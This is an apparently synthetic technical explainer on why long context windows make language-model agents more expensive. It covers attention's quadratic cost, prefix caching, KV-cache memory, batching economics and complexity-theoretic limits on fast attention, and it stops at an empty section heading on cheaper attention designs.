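# The Cost of Long Context Windows for Language Model Agents, and Why Output Quality Falls as They Fill

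## Context windows and how agents fill them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and writes a continuation, one small piece at a time. A language model agent runs such a model in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which outputs either another request or a statement that the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents of this kind for programming.

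A language model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's software sends it the task history again each time, with the latest result at the end. Longer inputs cost more because they take more computation and memory, and on many tasks models also answer less accurately as the input grows. An agent on a long task runs into both problems because almost everything it does lengthens its input.

### Tokens, context and the window

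A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, such as a short word, a fragment of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so a thousand words come to about 1,330 tokens. This ratio varies because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. According to Anthropic's *Token counting*, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30 percent more tokens than the previous one for the same prompt.

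The context is all the tokens the model receives at one step, where a step is one call to the model together with any tool calls it makes. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, call the word "considerably overloaded" and define it as the system instructions (standing orders from the agent's developer), the task, earlier model outputs, tool results and the rest of the conversation. The context length is the total number of these tokens.

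The context window is the largest context length that a model or its provider accepts. It is a fixed property of the product, while the context length changes at every step. An agent may run on a model with a window of a million tokens and have only 8,000 tokens of context at its first step. The window can also depend on the provider. In mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a window of a million tokens on Anthropic's own service and 200,000 on Microsoft's.

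Input and output both take up room in the window. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and at most 128,000 can be output (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

### Attention, prefill and decode

Nearly all current language models use a mechanism called attention, which is the reason context length matters so much to cost. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers, often several dozen. Attention is the part of each layer that lets a token draw on information from other tokens.

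The layer computes three shorter lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. A query is like a search term, a key is like the label on a folder, and a value is like the folder's contents. The layer processes a token by comparing its query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. For each comparison, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a higher total means a better match. It then converts the totals into positive weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

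In the sentence "The test failed because it imported the wrong module", the query for "it" might match the key for "test" well enough to give "test" a weight of 0.6, with the remaining 0.4 spread over the other words so far. The new list of numbers for "it" then carries information about the test. Each layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and different heads pick up different relations between words.

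Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its key and value stay the same however much text follows. Much of the engineering of long contexts relies on this.

A call to the model has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the input before writing anything. The hardware can process many input tokens at once, but the number of comparisons between tokens rises steeply with input length. During decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, comparing each new token's query with all the stored keys. The serving software keeps the keys and values of every processed token in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with each token in the context.

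Serving software can also keep the KV cache after a call ends. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the model can skip prefill for that part. This is prefix caching, which providers sell as prompt caching. A change near the top of the prompt makes the cache unusable from that point on, since every later key and value depended on the old wording.

### The agent loop, step by step

The conversation a user sees is a poor guide to the number of model calls behind it. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work, and divided the activity into sessions, requests and steps. A session is a series of steps that share one history. The user makes one or more requests in a session, and the agent usually takes several steps on each request before it answers. Each request starts with everything that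 earlier requests left in the history.

A four-step example shows how the history builds up, using representative token counts from a longer one in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. Before the user types anything, Claude Code has loaded about 7,850 tokens: 4,200 of system prompt, 1,800 of notes on the project's conventions, and smaller items such as the names of available tools. The user's request to fix a login bug then adds 45 tokens. The table leaves out the few dozen tokens in each request to open a file or run a command.

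| Step | Tokens the model receives | What the model writes | What joins the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,895 | A request to open the login file | The file, 2,400 tokens |
| 2 | 10,295 | An edit to the file | The edit, 400 tokens |
| 3 | 10,695 | A command to run the tests | The test output, 1,200 tokens |
| 4 | 11,895 | A closing summary for the user | The summary, 400 tokens |

The history never holds more than 12,295 tokens, but the model receives 40,780 tokens of input over the four steps. The file from step 1 is sent again in steps 2, 3 and 4, whether or not the model still needs it. If the user types a follow-up, the next call starts with those 12,295 tokens plus the new message. Anthropic's full version of the session, with more files and a second edit, reaches about 19,700 tokens by the end of the first request. Most of the additional tokens are file contents and other tool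 output that the user never sees in full.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same procedure in OpenAI's Codex agent. Codex sends the full list of items with each call: instructions, tool definitions, messages, the model's tool requests and their results. OpenAI's interface has an option to refer to the previous response instead, but Codex does not use it, mainly so that each call is self-contained and customers who forbid data storage can use the product. The old prompt is always an exact prefix of the new one, as prefix caching requires. To preserve this, when the working directory changes in the middle of a session, Codex appends a new message and leaves the outdated one in place, so even a correction makes the history longer.

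Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and these tokens also count towards the context window. Codex passes earlier reasoning back in encrypted form. In mid-2026, Anthropic's rule was to keep the reasoning through a run of tool calls and generally to drop it once the user sent a new message.

Providers bill these tokens in three categories. Fresh input is text the model has to prefill. Cache reads are input tokens served from the prefix cache at a discount. Output is what the model writes, including its reasoning, and has the highest price per token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has a separate rate for each. In the four-step example, if the cache starts empty and then serves all repeated input, the 40,780 input tokens divide into 11,895 fresh tokens and 28,885 cache reads. The 400 tokens of the edit are billed first as output and then, from step 3 on, as input.

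Real sessions are far more lopsided than that. The median step in the logs of Zhu and colleagues had about 119,000 tokens of cached history, 875 tokens of fresh input and 214 tokens of output. Across all 357,000 or so steps, the models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, a ratio of nearly 300 to one. Benchmark runs are also dominated by input, but less so. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the testing company Artificial Analysis counted 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for its set of nine evaluations, or about 100 to one. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because the models and tasks differ. Still, one would expect benchmarks to have the lower ratio, since a benchmark task is usually a single request with a clean start, whereas a developer keeps working in an existing session.

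In these logs, the context grew at nearly every step, by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. An agent that starts with 8,000 tokens and adds 1,750 a step would pass 200,000 tokens after about 110 steps, and a million after about 570. Most sessions end well before that. The median session had one request and 15 steps that followed a tool result, but the mean was 74 such steps, and one session in a hundred had more than 1,100. Zhu and colleagues estimate that about one session in ten came close enough to its limit to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces the history with a summary. The shorter half of the sessions contributed less than a tenth of the steps, which is why the median step could have 119,000 tokens of context before it even though the median session was so short.

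### How large current windows are

All four of Anthropic's current models have context windows of 1 million tokens, from Claude Fable 5.2, sold for the most demanding work, to the small and cheap Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. The newest large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also have million-token windows. They include Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Several other open-weight models have about a quarter of that. In the comparison by Belcak and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B have windows of 256,000 tokens, and Qwen 3 Coder Next has 262,000.

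Belcak and colleagues compare context windows to books, converting words to tokens at the usual rate of 1.33 tokens per word. That rate is too low for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives roughly 555,000 words per million tokens on the company's current tokenizer, which Fable 5.2 shares, and about 750,000 on its older one. The last column below applies the newer figure to the same word counts.

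| Book | Words | Tokens at 1.33 per word | Tokens at Anthropic's current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 27,000 | 37,000 | 49,000 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 48,000 | 64,000 | 86,000 |
| *Great Expectations* | 184,000 | 245,000 | 330,000 |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | 481,000 | 640,000 | 870,000 |
| *War and Peace* | 566,000 | 753,000 | 1,020,000 |

*Great Expectations* just fits into a window of 256,000 tokens, with little room left for an answer. *The Lord of the Rings* fits into a million tokens by both the usual words-to-tokens conversion and Anthropic's. *War and Peace* fits by the usual conversion but narrowly misses by Anthropic's. Two windows labeled "1M" can therefore differ by a quarter in how much English they hold. Belcak and colleagues call a context long at about 256,000 tokens or more, and short at roughly 16,000 to 50,000, though a short context can still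 hold a Hemingway novella.

### Long inputs and long horizons

A context can reach these lengths in two ways. In a long-input task, the material is large from the start, as when a model must answer a question about a stack of annual reports or a whole code repository. AA-LCR, one of the benchmarks that Belcak and colleagues use, has 100 questions, each about a set of real documents that totals about 100,000 tokens on average. The simplest way to run such a task is to put the question and all the documents into the prompt, which makes the context long at the first step, and that step may be the only one.

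A long-horizon task requires many actions in sequence, with later ones depending on what earlier ones found. The starting material can be tiny, and the context grows as the agent works. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public code repositories, contains tasks of this type. The agent gets a description of the problem and has to explore, edit and test until it has a fix. A context of 100,000 tokens builds up one file or test log at a time, and many of those tokens are of no further use a few steps later.

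Two tasks can therefore reach the same context length in quite different ways. A model that answers one question about 100,000 tokens of reports processes the reports once. An agent that reaches 100,000 tokens at the pace in the developers' logs has made more than fifty calls, and nearly all of them included its first tool result in the input. The contents also differ, because someone chose the reports for their relevance to the question, while the agent's context is full of failed attempts and outdated versions of files.

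Belcak and colleagues point out that an agent's designer can turn any long-input task into a long-horizon one by storing the input as a file and giving the model a tool to read parts of it. They do this with FRAMES, a benchmark of 824 questions that each require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Their agent searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia and opens articles one at a time instead of receiving them with the question, so the evidence enters the context gradually, along with any articles that turned out not to help.

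## Why reading a prompt costs quadratic compute

During prefill, a standard transformer processes each token separately and also compares tokens with each other. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the compute for the separate processing but quadruples the compute for the comparisons, which is why attention is called quadratic. Whether total prefill compute grows quadratically depends on the prompt's length and on the model's width, d, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent one token.

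### Counting the multiply-adds

The unit of work here is the multiply-add: multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total.

Each layer of the model has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, expanding its list of d numbers to 4d and then shrinking it back to d. Each step uses a matrix, a table of numbers learned in training, and every entry in the matrix requires one multiply-add per token. The two matrices have 4d² entries each, so the block needs 8d² multiply-adds per token. The attention block has four matrices of d² entries each. Three produce the query, key and value, and the fourth combines the results of the heads. They add 4d² multiply-adds, so the layer needs 12d² per token, or 12d²N for a prompt of N tokens.

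The comparisons come on top. Across all heads, a query has d numbers and so does a key, so comparing one token with another takes d multiply-adds. Adding the other token's value to the weighted average takes d more. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which gives about N²/2 pairs, and 2d times N²/2 is dN². So the cost of one layer is about

12d²N + dN²

The matrices and attention take equal compute when N = 12d. Most of the compute goes to the matrices in shorter prompts and to attention in longer ones.

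Published counts have the same form but different constants. Like the count above, *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) leaves out comparisons with later tokens because software can often skip them. Software that computes them anyway does 2dN² of attention work, which lowers the crossover to 6d. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide to these calculations, puts the crossover at 8d, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. Its count includes comparisons with later tokens and assumes a larger feed-forward block with three tables.

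Under the simple formula, the crossover is at 49,152 tokens for a model with d = 4,096. The table gives the work per layer in trillions of multiply-adds.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Matrices | Attention | Total | Total after doubling the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.21 | 2.04 times as much |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 2.34 times |
| 49,152 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 3 times |
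| 100,000 | 20 | 41 | 61 | 3.34 times |
| 1,000,000 | 201 | 4,096 | 4,297 | 3.91 times |

Attention is 2 percent of the prefill work at 1,000 tokens, where total work grows almost linearly with prompt length, and 95 percent at a million tokens. Going from 100,000 tokens to a million multiplies the work by 70. These figures do not apply to some recent models, whose attention designs skip most comparisons.

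A mixture-of-experts model reaches the crossover at a shorter context because it splits the feed-forward block into many smaller blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Each parameter a token passes through requires one multiply-add, so the crossover is the number of active parameters per layer divided by d. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) gives a formula of the same form for any model: twice the parameters, plus twice the product of the number of layers, the context length and the total width of the queries. Both terms are doubled because the formula counts multiplications and additions separately.

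If the experts that handle a token have 2d² parameters between them, instead of the dense block's 8d², the active total including attention's 4d² is 6d², and the crossover falls from 49,152 tokens to 24,576. The number of idle experts doesn't affect this. Halving the matrix work saves 49 percent of the compute on a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 16 percent on one of 100,000, because the comparisons take as much compute as before.

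### Many short prompts and cached prefixes

A prompt of 100,000 tokens needs a hundred times as much attention work as a hundred prompts of 1,000 tokens, because each of its tokens has on average a hundred times as many predecessors. Multiplying by the weight matrices takes the same work in both cases, so total compute differs only about threefold at d = 4,096, with 61 trillion multiply-adds per layer for the long prompt and 21 trillion for the short ones. For a million tokens of text, one prompt takes 21 times as much compute as a thousand prompts of 1,000 tokens.

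Prefix caching changes the arithmetic more. If the cache already holds the keys and values of P tokens and the prompt adds M new ones, the model runs only the new tokens through its matrices. Each new token must still attend to everything before it, which costs

12d²M + d(2PM + M²)

For a fixed number of new tokens, attention compute grows linearly with the length of the cached prefix. The machine reuses the prefix's cached keys and values, computes those of the new tokens, and writes only the new ones back to storage. *Mooncake* (2024), which describes a system for serving models, calls this procedure incremental prefill.

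The medians in the developers' logs were about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 fresh ones per step. In the example model, a step of that size takes about 1.0 trillion multiply-adds per layer. Without the cache, it would take 83 trillion, or about 80 times as much. The cached history still adds compute, since the same 875 tokens with nothing before them would take only 0.18 trillion. The compute for a single cached step is therefore far from quadratic in the length of its context, although the total over a long session has to be calculated separately.

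### Memory became linear, time did not

Until 2022, the usual way to compute attention also needed quadratic memory. The software computed the full table of scores between every query and every key, wrote it to the GPU's main memory, and read it back to turn the scores into weights. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, that table has ten billion entries. At two bytes each, they take up 20 gigabytes for one head in one layer. The A100, a leading GPU at the time, had 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory.

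*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to store the table. The obstacle was softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over the whole row, which seems to require the whole row at once. The algorithm instead works through the row in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip, keeping track of the largest score and the sum so far. When a new block changes these figures, the algorithm rescales the partial answer, adds the new block's contribution and discards the block. The result is exact, and the extra memory grows only in proportion to N.

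The number of operations is still proportional to N²d. In one test, a training pass of GPT-2 medium at 1,024 tokens, arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations because the method recomputes some scores to avoid storing them. The time still fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, because traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, points out that this traffic is still quadratic in the length of the input, with a much smaller constant. Doubling the length of a prompt doubles the memory for attention and quadruples the comparisons.

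### The argument that exact attention cannot be much faster

Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) argued in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that no algorithm can compute attention without roughly N² operations, though their argument depends on a conjecture about a different problem. The sizes of the input and output don't establish this, because attention takes in three tables with N rows and produces one more. The N-by-N table of weights is only an intermediate step, so an argument is needed to rule out algorithms that avoid computing all of it.

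That problem is satisfiability, which asks whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has up to k conditions on the variables and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. Trying all assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that no algorithm does much better once clauses are long enough. Specifically, for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which the problem takes at least 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

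The next step in the argument uses the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of N vectors made of zeros and ones, the problem is to determine whether some pair, one from each list, has no position where both vectors have a one. Checking every pair takes about N² steps. Satisfiability can be turned into this problem by splitting the n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible assignments. Each half-assignment becomes a vector with one position per clause, which holds a zero if the half-assignment satisfies that clause and a one if it doesn't. Two half-assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors have no position where both have a one. Each list has N = 2^(n/2) vectors, so N² = 2ⁿ. An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in N^1.9 steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which SETH rules out.

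Duman Keles and colleagues then show how attention can be used to solve the orthogonal vectors problem. They first convert the problem to asking whether any pair of vectors, one from each list, has a score of at least t, where the score is the number of ones in common. They use one list as queries and the other as keys, multiply the scores by a constant C, and choose the values so that each query's output is the sum of e^(C × score) over the other list. If every score is t − 1 or less, no output can exceed N·e^(C(t−1)). If some score reaches t, at least one output is e^(Ct) or more. Setting C to twice the natural logarithm of N makes the second figure N times the first, so for lists of 1,000 vectors, one matching pair produces an output at least a thousand times larger than any possible without a match. Checking the N outputs takes little time, so a fast algorithm for attention would give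 a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors, and through it for satisfiability.

This worked example leaves out softmax's division by the row sum, but Duman Keles and colleagues also prove a version that includes it. That version covers exact computation and any approximation with a fixed relative error below 100 percent in each output. It does not cover additive error, where each output may be off by a fixed amount. It also requires the dimension of the vectors to grow faster than the logarithm of N. Like nearly all such results, it is about the worst case, so an algorithm that was fast and accurate on ordinary text but failed on contrived inputs would not contradict it. The paper also shows that replacing the exponential with a polynomial of fixed degree gives an approximation in linear time, but the compute required rises exponentially with the degree.

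*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) gives a sharper boundary between almost linear and quadratic time. It allows a very small additive error and assumes vectors whose dimension is proportional to log N. The running time then depends on B, the largest absolute value in the query, key and value tables. If B grows more slowly than √(log N), attention takes almost linear time. Once B is of the order of √(log N), SETH implies that no algorithm can run in N^(2−ε) time for any fixed ε > 0.

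Small entries help because they keep the scores in a narrow range, where a low-degree polynomial can approximate the exponential. The table of weights then nearly equals the product of two thin tables, and the software can multiply the values by one and then the other without building the full table. With larger entries the exponential is too steep for this. Alman and Song show that fast attention would then solve approximate nearest-neighbour search, because the nearest pair of vectors produces the largest weight. This search looks for two vectors almost as close together as the closest pair, and SETH implies that it needs quadratic time.

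The fast case may be of limited use, because Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues find in *Support Basis* that the bound on entries rarely holds in practice. They propose a different decomposition of the attention table that does not need the bound.

### The hypothesis behind the argument is false

SETH was refuted in October 2026. Earlier that month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two other standard conjectures in the field: that finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero takes about n² steps, and that finding all shortest paths in a network takes about n³. Their method does not extend to satisfiability or orthogonal vectors, and they explain why those might need other techniques.

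A few weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms for satisfiability. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that these take 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) steps for any fixed clause length. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n the algorithms beat 2^((1−ε)n) for every ε below 1. That refutes SETH, along with the weaker exponential time hypothesis. The theorems on attention still show that fast attention would imply SETH is false, but since SETH is now known to be false, they no longer give a reason to think fast attention is impossible.

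Part of the argument still holds because it relies on the hardness of orthogonal vectors. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors gives one for satisfiability, but the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up orthogonal vectors. The conjecture that orthogonal vectors takes nearly N² steps was still open in November 2026. The proof by Duman Keles and colleagues starts from that problem, so their theorem can be restated without SETH. An exact attention algorithm that beat N² by a fixed power on every input would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Alman and Song's bound can also be restated this way. They derive the hardness of nearest-neighbour search from SETH, but Chen and Williams showed in 2019 that this search, with the two vectors drawn from separate lists, is equivalent to orthogonal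 vectors, so an algorithm that beat N² by a fixed power for one would give such an algorithm for the other.

It is now less clear how much confidence the orthogonal vectors conjecture deserves. Chukhin proved a version of it outright, but only for constant-depth circuits, which have a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates and are much weaker than ordinary programs. Brunner and colleagues point out that the new algorithms need a fixed limit on clause length, and that the corresponding hypothesis without a limit is still open. Splitting the variables works there too, so that hypothesis would also make orthogonal vectors hard. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a substitute hypothesis about a special family of formulas. These results are reasonable grounds to suspect that the N² barrier is real, but the decades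 of failed attempts that once supported SETH turned out to be poor evidence.

Even a refutation might only slightly reduce the compute needed to read a prompt. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's new algorithm for the three-number problem takes n^1.9992 steps instead of n². The same exponent for attention would save about 1 percent of the steps on a million-token prompt, ignoring hidden constants, which they describe as enormous for their own algorithms.

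## Why each new token costs more in a long context

During decoding, each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the work per token grows linearly with the context. Setting M = 1 in the formula for cached prefill gives about 12d² + 2dP multiply-adds per layer for one new token after P others. The first term is the same for every token, while the second grows with P. At d = 4,096, the second term exceeds the first once P passes 24,576, and a token written after 100,000 others takes about five times as much arithmetic as the first token.

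Memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, usually limits decode speed. A GPU has to fetch the weights and the cached keys and values from its main memory before it can use them, and bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that this memory can deliver. According to Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Nvidia's H100 GPU can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 2-byte numbers but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it needs to do about 295 operations per byte to stay busy. When it decodes a single request, it does only one multiplication and one addition for each 2-byte weight it reads, so its arithmetic units sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. In prefill, it uses each weight it reads for thousands of input tokens at once.

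GPUs' arithmetic speed has been growing faster than their memory bandwidth for years. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

### The size of the KV cache

The number of bytes that the KV cache needs for each token is

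2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. Each layer has 64 heads, but groups of eight share their keys and values, which leaves 8 key-value heads, each 128 numbers wide. With 2-byte numbers, that comes to 327,680 bytes per token. A context of 262,144 tokens, which is what "256K" usually means, takes up 86 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100. The weights need another 140 GB, so the model doesn't fit on a single H100 in this format even with an empty context.

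Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, or 500 GB after loading the weights. Ignoring the software's working space, this can hold the caches of 93 requests with 16,384 tokens each, or 5 requests with 262,144 tokens each.

Agents make this shortage worse because their caches take up space even while they wait for a tool to finish. In *TripleKV*, Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran up to 20 agents at once on one H100, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with a much smaller cache of about 98,000 bytes per token. An agent with 50,000 tokens of context needed a 4.9 GB cache, and the GPU had room for about six caches of that size. The GPU worked on only four to nine requests at a time, however many agents were active. The software moved idle caches to the server's ordinary memory or to disk, then had to load them back before those agents could continue. Reading a cache of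 about 5 GB from disk took 1 to 2.5 seconds, and at the busiest settings as many as half of the agents were waiting for a cache to load.

### Why long contexts weaken batching

Providers make decode affordable by batching. At each step, the GPU reads the weights once and uses them to write one token for every request in the batch, so the time spent on that read is spread across the requests. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that for short contexts, the best batch size is the one at which reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic, which is about 295 requests for an H100 and 2-byte weights.

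The requests can't share the cost of reading their caches in the same way, because each has its own. The bytes that the GPU reads for each output token are therefore

weights ÷ batch size + cache bytes per token × context length

The table applies this to Llama 3 70B.

| Requests in the batch | 16,384 tokens each | 131,072 tokens each | 262,144 tokens each | Increase from 16,384 to 262,144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
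| 1 | 145 GB | 183 GB | 226 GB | 1.6 times |
| 8 | 23 GB | 60 GB | 103 GB | 4.5 times |
| 32 | 9.7 GB | 47 GB | 90 GB | 9.3 times |

Batching 32 requests instead of running one cuts the data read per token 15-fold at the shortest context length but only 2.5-fold at the longest. Singh calculates that for this model, cache reads overtake weight reads at a context length of 427,000 tokens for a single request, 13,400 for a batch of 32 and 3,300 for a batch of 128. At Erdil's ideal batch size of 295, they do so at about 1,400 tokens, or a page or two of text.

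In practice the batch also has to shrink, since 32 requests of 262,144 tokens would need 2.7 TB for their caches alone. When memory is full, each step reads nearly all of it once, which takes an H100 about 24 milliseconds, and produces one token per request, so output per second depends on how many requests fit. The eight H100s above would produce about 17 times as much output per second with contexts of 16,384 tokens as with contexts of 262,144. This ratio is calculated from the hardware's specifications, and other overheads in real systems make the difference smaller.

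Timings on real hardware show the same dependence on batch size. In *CoMem*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the time per output token of DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, at different context lengths. With one request in the batch, the time hardly changed as the context grew. With 16, it stayed flat up to about 8,000 tokens and then rose linearly, and with 64 it rose linearly from the start. The time per token also rose with prompt length when they ran agents on SWE-bench Verified. The total time per step peaked around step 20 and then fell, which they attribute to agents finishing and leaving a smaller batch.

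### What Nvidia measured

Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia calculated the cost of this effect as part of their case for keeping agents' contexts short. They served three open-weight models on rented H100s with vLLM, an open-source serving program. For each window size, they sent requests with lengths drawn uniformly at random up to the limit and had the model generate exactly 1,024 tokens for each. Every request was the beginning of the same long text, which the model had already prefilled, so the test measured decode and left out the time spent reading the input. They raised the number of simultaneous requests and recorded the highest output rate vLLM reached without interrupting any request for lack of cache space.

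| Model | H100s | Number format | Cost of output at a 256K window, relative to 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 16 | 4-bit weights | 3.6 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 4-bit weights, 1-byte cache | 5.6 times |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 8 | 2-byte weights | 7 times |

The dollar costs are calculated from output rates at $3.85 per GPU-hour, the on-demand price from the cloud company Nebius in September 2026. Sixteen H100s cost $61.60 an hour at that price, so if they produced 1,000 tokens a second, a million tokens would cost about $17. The hourly price doesn't affect the ratios in the table, since each model ran on the same number of GPUs at every window size. Retail prices per token are mostly flat, so customers rarely notice that each token costs more to produce in a long context.

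The same team also tested five models, one request at a time, on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer with 128 GB of memory for running models locally. For several of the models, the time between tokens roughly doubled from the shortest context to the longest. One would expect a smaller slowdown than on the cloud servers, because a lone request can't share the time spent reading the model's weights with other requests, and that time is the same at any context length.

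### Very long outputs

Each token that the model writes also joins the cache, so the end of a long response costs more per token than the beginning. Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SnowballCost*, measured this by forcing models to keep writing, up to a million tokens. For one request with a short prompt and an output of L tokens, their formula for decode time is

cL + dL²

The first term covers reading the weights and a fixed overhead per token, and the second covers reading the growing cache. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with a million-token window, running in vLLM on four A800 GPUs (a variant of the A100), c was 5.7 milliseconds and d was 5.65 nanoseconds. By this formula, the first token takes 5.7 milliseconds and the millionth takes 17. Generating all million tokens takes a little over three hours, half of it spent reading the cache.

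Assuming that each token takes as long as it does in a response of 131,000 tokens underestimates the time for a million tokens. The measured time was 1.80 times that estimate on vLLM and 1.67 times on SGLang, another serving program. The formula was off by only 4.3 percent on vLLM after calibration on two shorter outputs.

Agents rarely write that much in one step, but every token they write requires reading the cache for the whole history, typically about 119,000 tokens in the developers' logs. The team's formula for batches gives an estimate of the effect. For the same model and GPUs, a step takes 5.69 milliseconds, plus 0.035 milliseconds for each request, plus 8.2 nanoseconds for each token in all the contexts combined. A batch of 32 requests with almost no context takes 6.8 milliseconds per step. If each request has 119,000 tokens of context, a step takes 38 milliseconds, or 5.6 times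 as long. This estimate extrapolates the formula, which the team fitted to outputs of up to 32,000 tokens and checked at 65,000.

In tests on vLLM, batching helped less as outputs grew. Running 64 requests at once produced 42 times as much output per second as running one when each response was 2,000 tokens long, but only 22.5 times as much when each was 32,000 tokens long.

In another test, a 72-billion-parameter model on eight A800s received 1,000 requests at once, 11 of which had very long responses. The other 989 finished within 105 seconds, hardly slower than without the long ones. The 11 took another three hours, during which output fell from about 3,700 tokens a second to 130. At the H100 price of $3.85 per GPU-hour, that would raise the cost of a million tokens from about $2.30 to $66, although A800s should be cheaper to rent. Part of the drop in output comes from having so few requests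 left to share each read of the model's weights. A provider's revenue grows in proportion to the length of a response, but the GPU time grows faster, so beyond some length, which depends on the provider's prices and costs, a response loses money.

### How far the ratios depend on the serving setup

The Nvidia team tested each model in only one configuration, so their results can't show why the ratio was 3.6 for one model and 7 for another. The models differ in architecture and number format, and one ran on half as many GPUs. Qwen 3 Coder Next had the steepest increase even though three quarters of its layers keep a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache.

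The test may also understate the cost for real agents. All the requests began with the same text, so the GPUs could store a single copy of the cache for that text. Agents working on different projects have different histories, and each history needs its own cache, so fewer agents would fit in memory at a 256K window.

The longest contexts in the test are close to the lengths people use with agents. Lengths spread evenly up to 256K average about 128,000 tokens, near the median history in the developers' logs. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) builds a benchmark from 393 recorded Claude Code sessions. In its runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens, and one in ten had more than 272,000. A 16K window would be too small for most of these requests unless the agent's software shortened the history.

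Compressing the weights but not the cache makes the cache a larger share of the data read at each step. With 4-bit weights, Llama 3 70B reads 35 GB of weights per step instead of 140 GB, so for a single request the cache becomes larger than the weights at about 107,000 tokens instead of 427,000.

Software can matter even more. Feng and colleagues calculated the output length at which reading the cache takes half the decode time. For a 72-billion-parameter model on four A800s, this length was 29,000 tokens with the basic attention code in Hugging Face's Transformers library and 1.26 million with SGLang. Adding GPUs also increases this length, because they speed up cache reads but do little to reduce the fixed overhead of each step. For the 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM, it rose from 560,000 tokens on one A800 to 1.01 million on four.

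Adding GPU memory increases the space for cached tokens by a larger percentage than it increases total memory, because the model's weights take up a fixed amount. Quilici and colleagues compared servers with Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B300 has 50 percent more memory, but its server had room for about 43 million cached tokens, nearly twice the B200 server's 22 million. With 384 agents running at once, the B300 server had 91 percent of its input tokens cached in GPU memory. The B200 server, with 196 agents, had only 73 percent cached there and had to fetch nearly 20 percent from ordinary memory.

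## Attention designs that cost less at length

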